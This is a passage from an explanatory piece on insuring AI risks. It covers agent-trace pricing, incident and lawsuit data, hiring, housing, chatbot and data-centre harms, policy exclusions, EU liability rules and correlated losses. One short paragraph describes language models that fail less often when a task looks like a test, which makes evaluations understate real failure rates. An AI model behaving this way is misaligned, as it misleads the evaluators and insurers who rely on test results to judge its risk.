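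Singh and colleagues' method can correct for this *covariate shift*, a change in the mix of inputs. The insurer gives each hot-climate battery five times its original weight and each mild-climate battery a little over half, which raises the estimate to 4.5 percent. This works only if the calibration set contains some batteries of every relevant kind. It doesn't work for *concept drift*, where the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes. If a new battery chemistry ages faster, reweighting the old readings won't correct the estimate. Prosiegel lists both kinds of change as risks to the insurer.

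Language models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. For example, a model might fail 2 percent of ordinary tasks but only 0.5 percent of those that look artificial to it. If 80 percent of the test tasks look artificial, the evaluation will show a failure rate of 0.8 percent. More tests of the same kind would make the insurer more confident in that figure without making it more accurate. Evidence from live use is a better check, if someone detects the failures.

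An average can also hide errors that fall on one group. In the hiring example, the software wrongly rejects ten of every 1,000 applicants over fifty. Suppose 9,000 younger people also apply each week and the software wrongly rejects nine of them. Older applicants face an error rate ten times as high, but the overall rate is 0.19 percent, so a guarantee of an overall rate below 0.5 percent would not pay out.

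The statistical method has the same limitation. Its guarantee applies to the average over all cases, and Singh and colleagues point out that, in general, no such method can guarantee the result for each individual case. Prosiegel's checklist for underwriters includes variation between subsets of the data, and checking this would reveal the problem if the test were large enough and the employer knew the applicants' ages. But a test of 1,000 applications with the same mix would include only 100 older applicants, with a 37 percent chance of no wrongful rejections among them.

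Munich Re offers cover for discrimination lawsuits and gives the screening of job applications as an example. Michael Berger of Munich Re, a co-author of the Singh paper, told Computer Weekly that the team converts the risk of discrimination into an error ratio based on a chosen type of fairness. That choice is difficult because, as Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* acknowledges, different measures of fairness can be impossible to satisfy together, and courts define discrimination differently from mathematicians.

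Suppose 20 percent of younger applicants and 10 percent of older applicants meet the requirements for a job. Software that made no mistakes would have equal error rates for both groups, but it would select younger applicants twice as often. Selecting both groups equally often would require mistakes. An insurer could therefore price a policy on equal error rates and then face a lawsuit over unequal selection. The error ratio is still useful for spotting a dangerous tool, but it doesn't measure how likely a claim is or how much a court would award.

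### Pricing from a record of the agent's actions

Xu and colleagues, university researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University, base the price on an agent's *trace*, the log of what it does during a task. They argue that an insurer should look at the customer, the task and the trace together, because the same model can be harmless for one customer and very costly for another. Traces from completed tasks help set the price, while the trace of a task in progress can trigger a human review before the agent does something irreversible.

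Their software sorts each action into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. Fixed rules then score the action for how hard it is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when it occurs and how clearly the log would link a loss to it. An action that changes nothing scores zero. The task's overall score, *R*, combines the average action with the riskiest ones, and the default formula turns it into a chance of loss:

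*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6*R*)).

In one example, an agent has to repair a program that reads dates and update a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions only read files or run checks. In the other two, it edits the program and then changes the live database without a trial run, which gives a score of 0.29 and a 22.1 percent chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Loadings and a $50 administrative charge bring the premium to $12,324, or 42 percent of the amount at stake. Few customers would pay that for one task, and a trial run would be cheaper. Under one set of thresholds in the paper, the system would stop the agent before it changed the database.

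The result depends heavily on how the score treats the riskiest actions. The example uses only the riskiest one, while the paper's general loss model averages the riskiest fifth, which here means two actions. Averaging them would lower the expected loss to about $3,800 and the chance of loss to about 13 percent, which is below the 15 percent threshold for stopping the agent.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real traces from coding agents. In the simulation, a single price for each product differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for the trace-based price. On the real traces, they used the scores to decide when a human should review the agent's work. This reduced the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent, to about $3,100. It required reviewing 18.8 percent of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers needed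 51.3 percent for the same reduction.

The pricing result is weaker than it looks because the simulation generates each trace from the task's hidden chance of failure. The trace-based estimates therefore rank the simulated tasks almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.948. Real traces are much less informative. In a separate check on 5,000 of them, the score would rank a risky task above a safe one about 64 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.637), compared with 50 percent for guessing.

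No insurer had paid claims on any of these tasks, so the losses on the real traces are estimates too. Xu and colleagues based the size of the losses on 31 public cases, and also used the rules that produced the estimates to help calculate the trace-based prices. An expert who reviewed 300 traces accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged, but fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss for only 53.7 percent of the traces and partly endorsed it for the rest. The results support reviewing irreversible actions more strongly than they support any particular premium. Xu and colleagues present them as evidence about which policies work better, and warn against using the figures as insurance rates.

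### What incident and lawsuit counts reveal

Insurers can use public records to look at the whole market. In an appendix, Trout and colleagues compare an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI with an index of its use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100 percent a year and use by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the whole period.

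Even if that trend is real, premiums shouldn't necessarily fall. The incident index almost quadrupled in two years because use grew so quickly. An insurer charging by headcount would have faced more and more claims from the same customers, while one charging by use could have lowered its rate. The index also gives minor and fatal errors equal weight. Trout and colleagues believe the most serious incidents are becoming more expensive, citing a growing number of wrongful death lawsuits.

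The size of the decline depends on what one compares.

| Incidents | Use | Period | Change in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | Combined index | 2023–2025 | −80% |
| Publicly reported incidents | Business spending on AI models | 2023–2025 | −91% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending on AI models | 2023–2025 | −88% |
| OpenAI's moderation actions and reports | ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | −12.5% |

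The last row is the only one that compares incidents and use at the same company, and it shows by far the smallest decline. But it covers only one year, and moderation figures may rise because a company gets better at detecting misuse. The combined index has the same problem because it counts banned accounts and blocked content alongside actual harm. Counts of publicly reported incidents may instead fall because journalists lose interest in failures as they become routine.

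Trout and colleagues recalculated the decline 45 times, leaving out one or two data sources each time, and found it 44 times. This shows that no single source drives the result, but recalculating this way can't correct for a bias that several sources share. They acknowledge that three years of data are too few to establish a trend statistically. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI is insurable, carried out the analysis.

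Lawsuit counts are closer to what a liability insurer needs, but they vary so widely that an insurer's estimate of claim frequency would depend heavily on which count it used. Trout and colleagues cite a count of about 800 suits by US consumers in 2025, up 140 percent from 2024. For their own index, they searched a George Washington University database and found only 173 suits about generative or other advanced AI from 2023 through 2025. Neither count measures losses, because a suit may fail or settle for a small amount.

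The main gap in public incident databases is cost. Trout and colleagues say the databases rarely if ever include dollar figures, so an insurer can find cases of chatbots defaming people but can't work out the average payment. The databases also tend to lack the technical logs needed to tell whether the model, the customer's settings or a user caused a failure. Developers and the businesses that use AI have more detail about their own failures, and insurers have records of what they paid. US law already allows insurers to pool claims data, so Trout and colleagues blame competition for the lack of sharing. They want insurers to build a common database. They also want governments to require companies to disclose severe incidents, because they doubt developers will volunteer damaging information.

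Better data for insurers might not improve the data on community-level harm. The lawsuit index leaves out hiring algorithms, credit scoring and facial recognition unless they involve generative AI or a large language model. Trout and colleagues also note that public databases often include diffuse social harms that don't interest insurers because nobody can sue over them. A database built around insurance claims could easily omit these harms, even when one system has affected thousands of people.

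## Ongoing harms to communities: which become insured claims and at what price

The price of liability cover depends on how much harm turns into claims, and most community-level harm never leads to a payout. Before an insurer pays, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to an AI system and have a legal right to sue over it. The claimant then has to win or settle, and the defendant's policy has to cover that kind of loss.

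### From harm to premium

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants a year, and each loses $3,000 on average. The harm totals $30 million a year. The table gives invented odds that a claim gets past each step before the policy applies.

| Step | What can stop a claim | Odds of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the pattern | Each applicant sees only one rejection | 50% |
| Someone traces it to the tool | The employer doesn't say which software it used or how it scored people | 50% |
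| The applicants have a right to sue | The law may not cover the group, the harm or the company | 80% |
| They win or settle | Proof is expensive, and a court may break up the group | 50% |

Multiplying the odds gives a 10 percent chance of a settlement in any year. If the settlement pays a tenth of the harm, or $3 million, and the defence costs $2 million, the insurer's expected loss is

0.10 × ($3 million + $2 million) = $0.5 million.

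The price before loadings is $500,000, or 1.7 percent of the $30 million harm. Loadings might double it to $1 million, or 3.3 percent. The applicants recover an average of $300,000 a year, and if their lawyers take a third, the rest comes to $20 for each person who lost $3,000.

The insurer could also go a long time without learning much. The applicants lose $300 million over ten years, yet there is a 35 percent chance that the insurer pays no settlements in that time.

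Changes in the law or in the policy can move the price a great deal, even if the tool stays the same.

| Assumption changed | Insurer's expected loss | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 million | 1.7% |
| The insurer also spends $2 million on each suit that fails | $0.7 million | 2.3% |
| Settlements pay half of the harm | $1.7 million | 5.7% |
| The employer has to disclose the tool and its errors, so the first two steps are certain | $2.0 million | 6.7% |
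| Full disclosure, and settlements pay half of the harm | $6.8 million | 22.7% |
| The policy excludes discrimination | $0 | 0% |

In this example, disclosure raises the insurer's cost more than a fivefold increase in settlements does. Few firms will disclose voluntarily. Trout and colleagues report that lawyers sometimes bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and that this has happened in cyber insurance.

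Trout and colleagues describe diffuse societal harms as "not insurable because not litigable." One of their tests of insurability, that losses be definite in time, place, amount and cause, helps explain the remark. A rejected applicant knows the date of the rejection but rarely the cause, and can only guess at the amount of the loss. The remark fairly describes what insurers will pay for today. But some harms are easier to sue over than others, and a legislature can make suing easier or harder much faster than engineers can change the harm.

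### Hiring, housing, chatbots and data centres

Derek Mobley filed the best-known lawsuit over a hiring tool, *Mobley v. Workday*, in 2023, after employers that used Workday's recruitment software rejected him more than 100 times. Such suits are rare, even though more than 80 percent of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Experts told the reporter that applicants often don't know when an employer uses AI, and that suing over new technology is complicated.

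Mobley's case has passed several of the steps. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a collective action on the age discrimination claims, which let Mobley's lawyers notify other applicants aged 40 and over (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, 2025). The test for preliminary certification is easy to pass. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), employers typically ask the court to break up the group once both sides have exchanged evidence, and the court then examines much more closely whether the group's members have enough in common.

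People also had to opt in to the case by March 7, 2026, according to Wiggins Childs (2026), one of the firms representing the applicants. In an ordinary class action, members are included unless they opt out. The difference matters a lot when losses are small. If only 5 percent of the 10,000 applicants in the invented example joined, the harm at stake in court would fall from $30 million to $1.5 million.

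In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can protect applicants who live and apply outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also let a claim proceed that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools consider only qualifications. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that in July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring *disparate impact* claims under federal age law. Such claims challenge a practice that harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court had decided whether the software discriminates.

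Enforcement now depends more on private suits because the federal government does less of it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

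Whom the applicants sue also matters to insurers. Mobley sued the software supplier, Workday, so a settlement would most naturally fall under Workday's professional liability cover. An insurer that sold employment practices cover to one of the employers might receive no claim, even though the rejections happened in its customer's hiring.

Tenants can find it easier to trace a decision. US law generally requires a landlord who rejects someone because of a screening report to tell that person and name the company that supplied it. Mary Louis, who had a housing voucher, became the lead plaintiff against SafeRent Solutions after learning that a screening service had turned down her application for a flat in Massachusetts. The suit alleged that SafeRent's scores particularly harmed Black and Hispanic applicants by relying on credit history and giving no weight to vouchers. SafeRent denied wrongdoing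 but agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including legal fees, and a federal judge approved the settlement in November 2024. For five years, the company also cannot show scores for voucher holders unless outside experts validate them. The payment fits easily within an ordinary policy limit. The change to the scores may be worth more to future tenants, but it would not appear as a payment in an insurer's claims data.

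Lawsuits over chatbots and mental health have advanced furthest when one person suffered extreme harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The family of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his death. Trout and colleagues expect wrongful death cases to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each because the defendants are rich and the victims are young.

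Chat logs make such cases easier to trace than a hiring decision, but they are much less help to people with milder injuries. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which at 800 million users would be 1.2 million people a week. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's distress, which each claimant would have to prove. If chatbots also cause milder, more common harms, an insurer that priced chatbot harm from lawsuits would count a few terrible cases and almost none of the common ones.

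Residents near data centres have a harder time proving their claims. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, notified the AI company xAI that it intended to sue over gas turbines at a data centre in Memphis. It alleged that xAI was running the turbines without the permits required by the Clean Air Act. The county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines the following month. Under the act, a court can order a polluter to comply and pay penalties, but the penalties go mainly to the US Treasury. Residents who want compensation for asthma or lost property value have to bring a separate claim, such as one for nuisance or negligence.

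Suppose 1,000 people near a data centre each have a serious asthma attack every year, and the centre's turbines cause 50 of the attacks. Statistics might establish the number caused by the turbines fairly well. But the chance that the turbines caused any one patient's attack is only 5 percent, and courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not. All 1,000 patients could lose in court, including the 50 whom the turbines made ill. At $10,000 per attack, the turbines would cause $500,000 of harm a year, and the insurer would expect to pay only legal costs.

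### Illinois and the price of a fingerprint

Illinois lawmakers removed most of these obstacles for one kind of harm. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. It sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. A worker who has to press a finger on a scanner knows what happened and who did it, and doesn't need to prove the size of the loss.

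The amount then depends on what counts as a violation. The restaurant chain White Castle scanned employees' fingerprints to give them access to computers and pay records. In February 2023 the court ruled, by four votes to three, that each scan without consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 current and former workers. That is about $1.8 million per worker, equivalent to 1,800 scans at $1,000 each.

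| Way of counting | Damages for 9,500 workers |
|---|---|
| One violation per worker, negligent | $9.5 million |
| One violation per worker, intentional or reckless | $47.5 million |
| One violation per scan, White Castle's estimate | More than $17 billion |

The workers' injury is the same in every row. The majority said judges could award less than the full amount and invited the legislature to clarify the law. White Castle later agreed to settle for about $9.4 million, close to the lowest figure in the table.

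In August 2024 Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act. A company that repeatedly collects the same person's biometric data by the same method owes that person damages for the collection at most once, and the same limit applies to repeated disclosure to the same recipient. Federal judges in Illinois soon disagreed about whether the change covered suits that workers had already filed. For new claims, an insurer can again estimate the largest likely award from the number of employees.

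Insurers had been covering some of this risk without meaning to. In 2021 the Illinois Supreme Court required West Bend Mutual to defend a tanning salon under a general liability policy that didn't mention biometrics. Other insurers argued that an older exclusion for violations of certain statutes applied, but courts disagreed about its scope. Many insurers therefore added exclusions that name biometric data, and some now offer only a small amount of cover for legal costs.

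Illinois is good evidence that diffuse harms can become insurable, because a clear right to sue produced claims on a large scale. But damages for each scan made the possible loss so large that insurers had a strong reason to stop covering these claims. Without insurance, workers depend on the employer's own money for compensation. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave claimants a 23 percent stake in Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, because the company couldn't afford a fixed sum. The claimants' lawyers valued the stake at about $52 million. A company like this, with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, is called *judgment-proof*.

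### Policy terms that limit recurring harm

Even a successful claimant may find that the defendant's insurer doesn't have to pay, for example because the harm doesn't count as an accident.

Meta's dispute with its insurers is the largest recent test of whether liability insurance covers ongoing harms to communities. Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued the company, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and that the apps harmed children's mental health. General liability policies pay for injury caused by an "occurrence," which they define as an accident. In February 2026, Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court ruled that Hartford, Chubb and more than 20 other insurers didn't have to defend Meta. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026) explains that the judge applied California law.

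The dispute was over whether the injuries or the conduct behind them had to be accidental. Meta argued that it never intended anyone to become depressed or addicted, so the injuries were accidents even though its design choices were deliberate. The insurers replied that deliberate conduct leading directly to harm is not an accident, whatever the company intended. Rennie agreed with the insurers and based the decision only on the complaints' allegations, Carrier Management reported. In the judge's view, even the negligence claims described deliberate acts.

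Lawyers who represent policyholders dislike this reasoning. Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, call the decision "significant and potentially troubling." They have a point, because companies choose nearly every feature of a product on purpose. Taken far enough, the insurers' argument would leave a manufacturer without cover whenever a deliberate design turned out to be dangerous, and protection against that risk is one of the main reasons to buy liability insurance. The insurers' case is stronger where a company allegedly knew about the harm and kept the feature, because a premium for accidents would not have included the risk of such conduct.

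The ruling covers only the cost of defending the suits and leaves open whether the insurers must pay for judgments or settlements. Courts usually treat the duty to defend as broader than the duty to pay, so Meta's chances of getting those payments covered look poor. Other companies may do better in other courts. Meta tried and failed to move its dispute to California. Google, facing similar suits, filed there only 16 days before the insurer AIG brought a competing case in Delaware. *Google steers social media coverage dispute with AIG to California* (Santiago, 2026) reports that the Delaware court then paused AIG's case.

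Because of the ruling, people who sue technology companies may improve their chances of winning with an argument that makes insurance less likely to cover the claim. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law of 1996, largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, so plaintiffs attack the platforms' design instead. Recamara (2026), in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, points out that this argument also helps insurers refuse cover, because it presents the harm as the result of deliberate business decisions.

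Whether insurers pay may not matter much to Meta's victims, since the company can pay from its own funds. *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling* (Salimbene and Fliegel, 2026) reports that a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for millions of dollars in March 2026. In August, an appeals court allowed thousands more suits to go ahead (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims*, 2026). But a small company that makes companion chatbots could go bankrupt after one such verdict. If a court treated the company's design as deliberate, the families might get very little. A single harmful answer that the company neither planned nor expected would be easier to call an accident than a feature built to keep users talking.

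The accident test matters less for hiring tools. Employment practices and professional liability policies generally cover "wrongful acts," which don't have to be accidents, although they usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing. A disparate impact claim fits this cover fairly well because the applicants don't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. If they do prove intent, they may win a larger award, but the defendant's insurance may not cover it.

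#### Known losses

An insurer also won't cover a loss that the customer already knows about. Suppose an employer's audit in March finds that its hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants, and the employer renews its policy in July without fixing the tool or mentioning the audit. In October, the tool wrongly rejects another older applicant. Because the employer already knew about the problem, the insurer could refuse the claim or try to cancel the policy for a false answer on the renewal form. General liability policies likewise tend to exclude an injury that continues into the policy period if the customer knew about it before the policy began.

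Insurers need to exclude harms that a firm knew about before it bought the policy, because otherwise the firm could insure itself against a lawsuit it expected. But this rule affects recurring harm the most, and it can give a firm that would rather not test its software a reason to avoid finding out about the harm.

#### Related claims

Policies often combine claims that arise from the same mistake, which matters particularly for AI. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated inspection system that passes an entire run of faulty products, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

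Suppose the hiring tool runs for five years and each year's applicants settle for $3 million, or $300 per person. The employer's policy has a limit of $5 million a year and a deductible of $100,000 per claim. Defence costs aside, the insurer's payment depends on how the policy counts claims.

| What counts as one claim | Insurer pays over five years | Employer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Each applicant's loss | $0 | $15 million |
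| All the losses in one year | $14.5 million | $0.5 million |
| All the losses from the same tool | $5 million | $10 million |

If each applicant's loss is a separate claim, every payment falls below the deductible. If the policy treats all five years as one claim, a single limit applies to all the losses. Neither side can know in advance which rule it will prefer, because an insurer wants to count claims separately when they are many and small, but combine them when the total is large.

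The year of the policy also matters. Many professional liability policies apply when someone makes a claim, but older general liability policies apply to injuries that happen while the policy is in force, even if the suit comes much later. Insurance Business' *Meta's insurers win child harm defense battle in Delaware court* notes that Hartford insured "The Face Book, Inc." from 2004 to 2007. Hartford went to court over those policies in 2024, almost two decades after selling them to a young start-up, and the premiums could hardly have included a charge for today's litigation.

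#### Fines and pollution

Liability policies often exclude fines, and many US states restrict insurance for penalties and punitive damages. These limits prevent a company from paying a premium to escape punishment, but they also mean that government enforcement, such as the Clean Air Act penalties in a data centre case, can be missing from an insurer's loss data.

Since the mid-1980s, standard general liability policies have also excluded most pollution. Residents who proved that turbine exhaust made them ill would probably have to rely on the operator's money or on a separate environmental policy. The buyer of such a policy would normally have to disclose the turbines, and the insurer might cover only sudden leaks or exclude emissions that the operator expects. Daily exhaust is a predictable result of running the plant, so it fits poorly with any insurance against accidents. Newer exclusions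 for generative AI could reduce cover further.

### Who can claim under the EU's new rules

The European Union will soon make it easier for some people harmed by AI to get compensation. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, even if they took reasonable care. This includes defects caused by a later update, or by the lack of a security update, while the manufacturer still controls the software.

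Under the new directive, people can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as for damage to private property and the loss of personal data. They no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, as they did under the earlier directive. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a likely defect or causal link unless the company shows otherwise.

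The new rules could matter a great deal in a case about a chatbot and a teenager's mental illness. The family would need medical evidence of the injury, but it would not have to show that the developer was careless, and it might not have to explain how the model produced a particular answer. If the new rules double the chance of a successful claim, they double the insurer's expected payments. Insurers may also wait longer to learn their costs, because the usual ten-year limit on liability rises to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

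Rejected job applicants gain almost nothing from the directive, because it does not make discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss grounds for a claim on their own. Residents near a data centre gain little either, because exhaust from a plant that works as designed doesn't result from a defective product. Europeans in these groups still depend on discrimination, data protection and environmental law. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that the EU also considered an AI Liability Directive but never adopted it. That directive would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, potentially including those for discrimination.

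### Paying communities directly

Communities can sometimes receive money without each victim proving a case. In August 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and said most of it would fund treatment for young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Later that month, the State of Delaware's *AG Jennings announces largest Big Tech settlement in history* (2026) described a $12.1 billion settlement between Meta and a group of states. Delaware will receive up to $103 million and plans to invest in children's mental health. Teenagers can use services funded this way without showing that Instagram caused their illness.

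These payments still came from lawsuits and depended on a state willing to sue and a defendant able to pay. The amounts also have no fixed relation to the harm. Shortly before the settlement, Recamara reported that 30 states were seeking more than $1 trillion from Meta at trial.

#### A compensation fund

A fund could pay people who meet set conditions, without a finding of fault. Tran discusses vaccine injury schemes and nuclear liability as possible models for AI. The US vaccine programme collects 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against, and people with recognised injuries can receive compensation without proving the manufacturer was negligent.

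If the hiring tool in the earlier example screens 10 million applications a year, a levy of $3 per application would raise the full $30 million. Administrative costs of a fifth of that sum would raise the levy to $3.60. The liability insurer's expected loss was $0.5 million, or five cents per application. The difference is roughly the harm that applicants now bear themselves.

The fund would then have to identify the applicants the tool wrongly rejected. Suppose the tool rejects 200,000 older applicants a year, of whom 10,000 should have passed. If the fund can't tell them apart and divides $30 million equally, each person gets $150. Those who lost $3,000 recover a twentieth of it, and 95 percent of the money goes to people the tool correctly rejected. Running the old applications through a corrected tool could narrow the group, if employers kept the data and the parties could agree on what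 "corrected" means.

Tran also questions whether the public should pay for private technological risk when an AI product offers no clear public benefit comparable to vaccination. This is a good objection to a taxpayer-financed fund, but it largely doesn't apply to one financed by a levy on AI companies. The harder problem is setting the levy high enough. The United States taxes coal to support miners with black lung disease when their former employers can't pay, yet the fund has had to borrow billions of dollars from the Treasury. AI companies would have the same reason as coal companies to argue for a low rate. Unless the fund measures developers' error rates, it would also have to charge careful and careless developers the same rate.

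#### A policy with a measured trigger

*Index insurance* pays when a measurement passes an agreed level, whatever the policyholder's actual loss. A drought policy, for example, might pay when rainfall drops below a set amount. No one has to inspect the field, which makes small policies affordable. Trout and colleagues cite the use of index insurance in developing countries, where it has helped subsistence farmers invest in fertiliser and hardier crops.

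A policy of this kind could protect residents near a data centre. Suppose it pays each of 2,000 households $50 for every day on which an independent monitor records air pollution above a set level. With ten such days in an average year, the expected annual payment is $1 million, and a 30 percent loading makes the premium $1.3 million. Residents would not need a lawyer or medical proof to be paid.

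They would face *basis risk*, the chance that the payment doesn't match the loss. Wildfire smoke could trigger a payment while the turbines were off, and wind could carry exhaust into people's homes without it reaching the monitor. Using several monitors would reduce the problem, as would subtracting the pollution measured upwind. The operator should not control where the monitors are placed.

If residents buy the policy, they finance their own compensation and the operator pays nothing. A local authority could instead require the operator to buy the policy for them as a condition of its permit. The residents would then hold the right to payment, which they don't under liability cover.

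Insurance is still a poor way to pay for harm that everyone expects. If pollution exceeds the limit on about ten days every year, the operator could pay the households $1 million directly and save the $300,000 loading. A policy is useful for an unusual year with 100 such days, when the payments would reach $10 million. The cheapest arrangement would probably combine a regular fee for ordinary years with index insurance for bad ones.

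Hiring tools are harder to cover this way because nobody routinely publishes a suitable measurement. New York City comes closest. Since 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits, which compare how often the tools select people of different sexes and ethnic groups. An insurer could pay applicants from a group whose selection rate fell below an agreed share of the highest rate. However, a low rate doesn't prove that the tool made mistakes, and the employer pays for the audit. The rules also don't require a comparison by age, so the audits couldn't be used to trigger payments to the older applicants in the example.

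## Correlated losses: when many policyholders claim at once

Insurance works best when one policyholder's losses are unrelated to another's. Losses that share a cause tend to occur together, and even a weak link between them can undo most of the benefit of selling many policies. Actuaries usually measure this link by *correlation*, which for insurance losses mostly lies between 0 (no tendency to rise together) and 1 (always rising and falling together in exact proportion).

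Suppose an insurer has *n* policies. Each policy's yearly claims have variance σ², the square of the standard deviation, and every pair of policies has correlation ρ. The variance of total claims adds up the variance of every policy and a further amount for every pair:

Var(total) = *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ².

With 10,000 policies, the sum has 10,000 terms for single policies and almost 100 million for pairs. If ρ is only 0.01, the pairs still contribute about 100 times as much variance as the single policies. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of

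√(1 + 9,999 × 0.01) ≈ 10.

Dividing the total variance by *n*² gives the variance of the average claim per policy:

σ² ÷ *n* + (1 − 1 ÷ *n*)ρσ².

As the insurer sells more policies, σ² ÷ *n* shrinks toward zero, but the rest of the variance approaches ρσ². At a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 policies diversify risk no better than 99 independent ones, and a million no better than 100.

### What a small correlation costs

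*The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) calculates how correlation between losses affects the price of 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 loss. The insurer wants enough money to survive all but one year in 200. The table extends the paper's example with a row for a correlation of 0.01 and a last column in which the insurer raises capital from shareholders at 10 percent a year.

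| Correlation | Standard deviation of total claims | Money needed | Price per policy if premiums supply it all | Price per policy if shareholders supply the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.10 million | $1.26 million | $126 | $103 |
| 0.01 | $1.00 million | $3.58 million | $358 | $126 |
| 0.1 | $3.15 million | $9.11 million | $911 | $181 |

Kousky and Cooke estimate that a homeowner with $20,000 of wealth would pay at most about twice the expected loss, or $200. If premiums have to supply all the money for claims, a correlation of 0.01 between losses is enough to push the price above that limit. With outside capital, insurers can still sell the coverage at a correlation of 0.1. Kousky and Cooke acknowledge that cheaper capital would lower the price, but the difference is large enough to change their conclusion. Small correlations matter most where capital is scarce, as it is likely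 to be for a new risk like AI.

Small correlations between losses are very hard to detect. Kousky and Cooke compared yearly flood insurance claims from 500 random pairs of US counties and found an average correlation of 0.04. In 91 percent of the pairs, the correlation was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they compared the total claims of random groups of 100 counties, the average correlation between groups rose to 0.23, and with groups of 500 it reached 0.71. *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence* (Cooke, Kousky and Joe, 2010) describes this effect as elementary but underappreciated.

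In the flood data, a correlation had to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant. Insurers have about three years of data on generative AI, and with three yearly observations a correlation would have to exceed 0.99. Finding no significant correlation in AI claims is therefore almost no evidence that the claims are uncorrelated.

Correlation grows when policies are pooled into large groups, which is a particular problem for reinsurers. If the claims on any two policies have a correlation of 0.01, the total claims of two insurers with 10,000 policies each have a correlation of 0.99. A reinsurer that covers both insurers therefore gets almost no benefit from diversification.

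### Common shocks

The prices in the table assume that total claims follow a bell curve. That is reasonable for thousands of independent policies, but correlated claims can follow very different patterns. In a *common-shock model*, the correlation comes from a shared event. In most years the event doesn't happen and policyholders claim independently, but when it does, every policyholder's chance of a claim jumps.

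Each row below describes 10,000 policies with average claims of $1 million a year and a correlation of 0.01. The rows differ only in how often the shock occurs.

| How often the shock occurs | Claims in an ordinary year | Claims in a shock year | Money needed for all but one year in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 10 | $0.7 million | $4.0 million | $4.3 million |
| 1 year in 100 | $0.9 million | $10.9 million | $10.9 million |
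| 1 year in 1,000 | $1.0 million | $32.5 million | $1.2 million |

The $3.6 million estimate from the bell curve is wrong in every row. The insurer needs to know what could cause losses for many of its customers at once and how often that could happen, and it can't learn either from a correlation.

Xu and colleagues use a common-shock model for AI agents to prove that selling more policies doesn't protect an underfunded insurer. If the insurer's assets per policy are less than the average claim in a shock year, its chance of ruin settles at or above the chance of the shock as it adds policies. They also calculate the average yearly cost to a provider of a shock that has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year and would cost $50,000 per customer. That average is only a hundredth of what the shock would cost the provider in the year it happened.

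| Customers | Average cost per year | Bill in the shock year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $50 million | $5 billion |
| 1 million | $500 million | $50 billion |
| 10 million | $5 billion | $500 billion |

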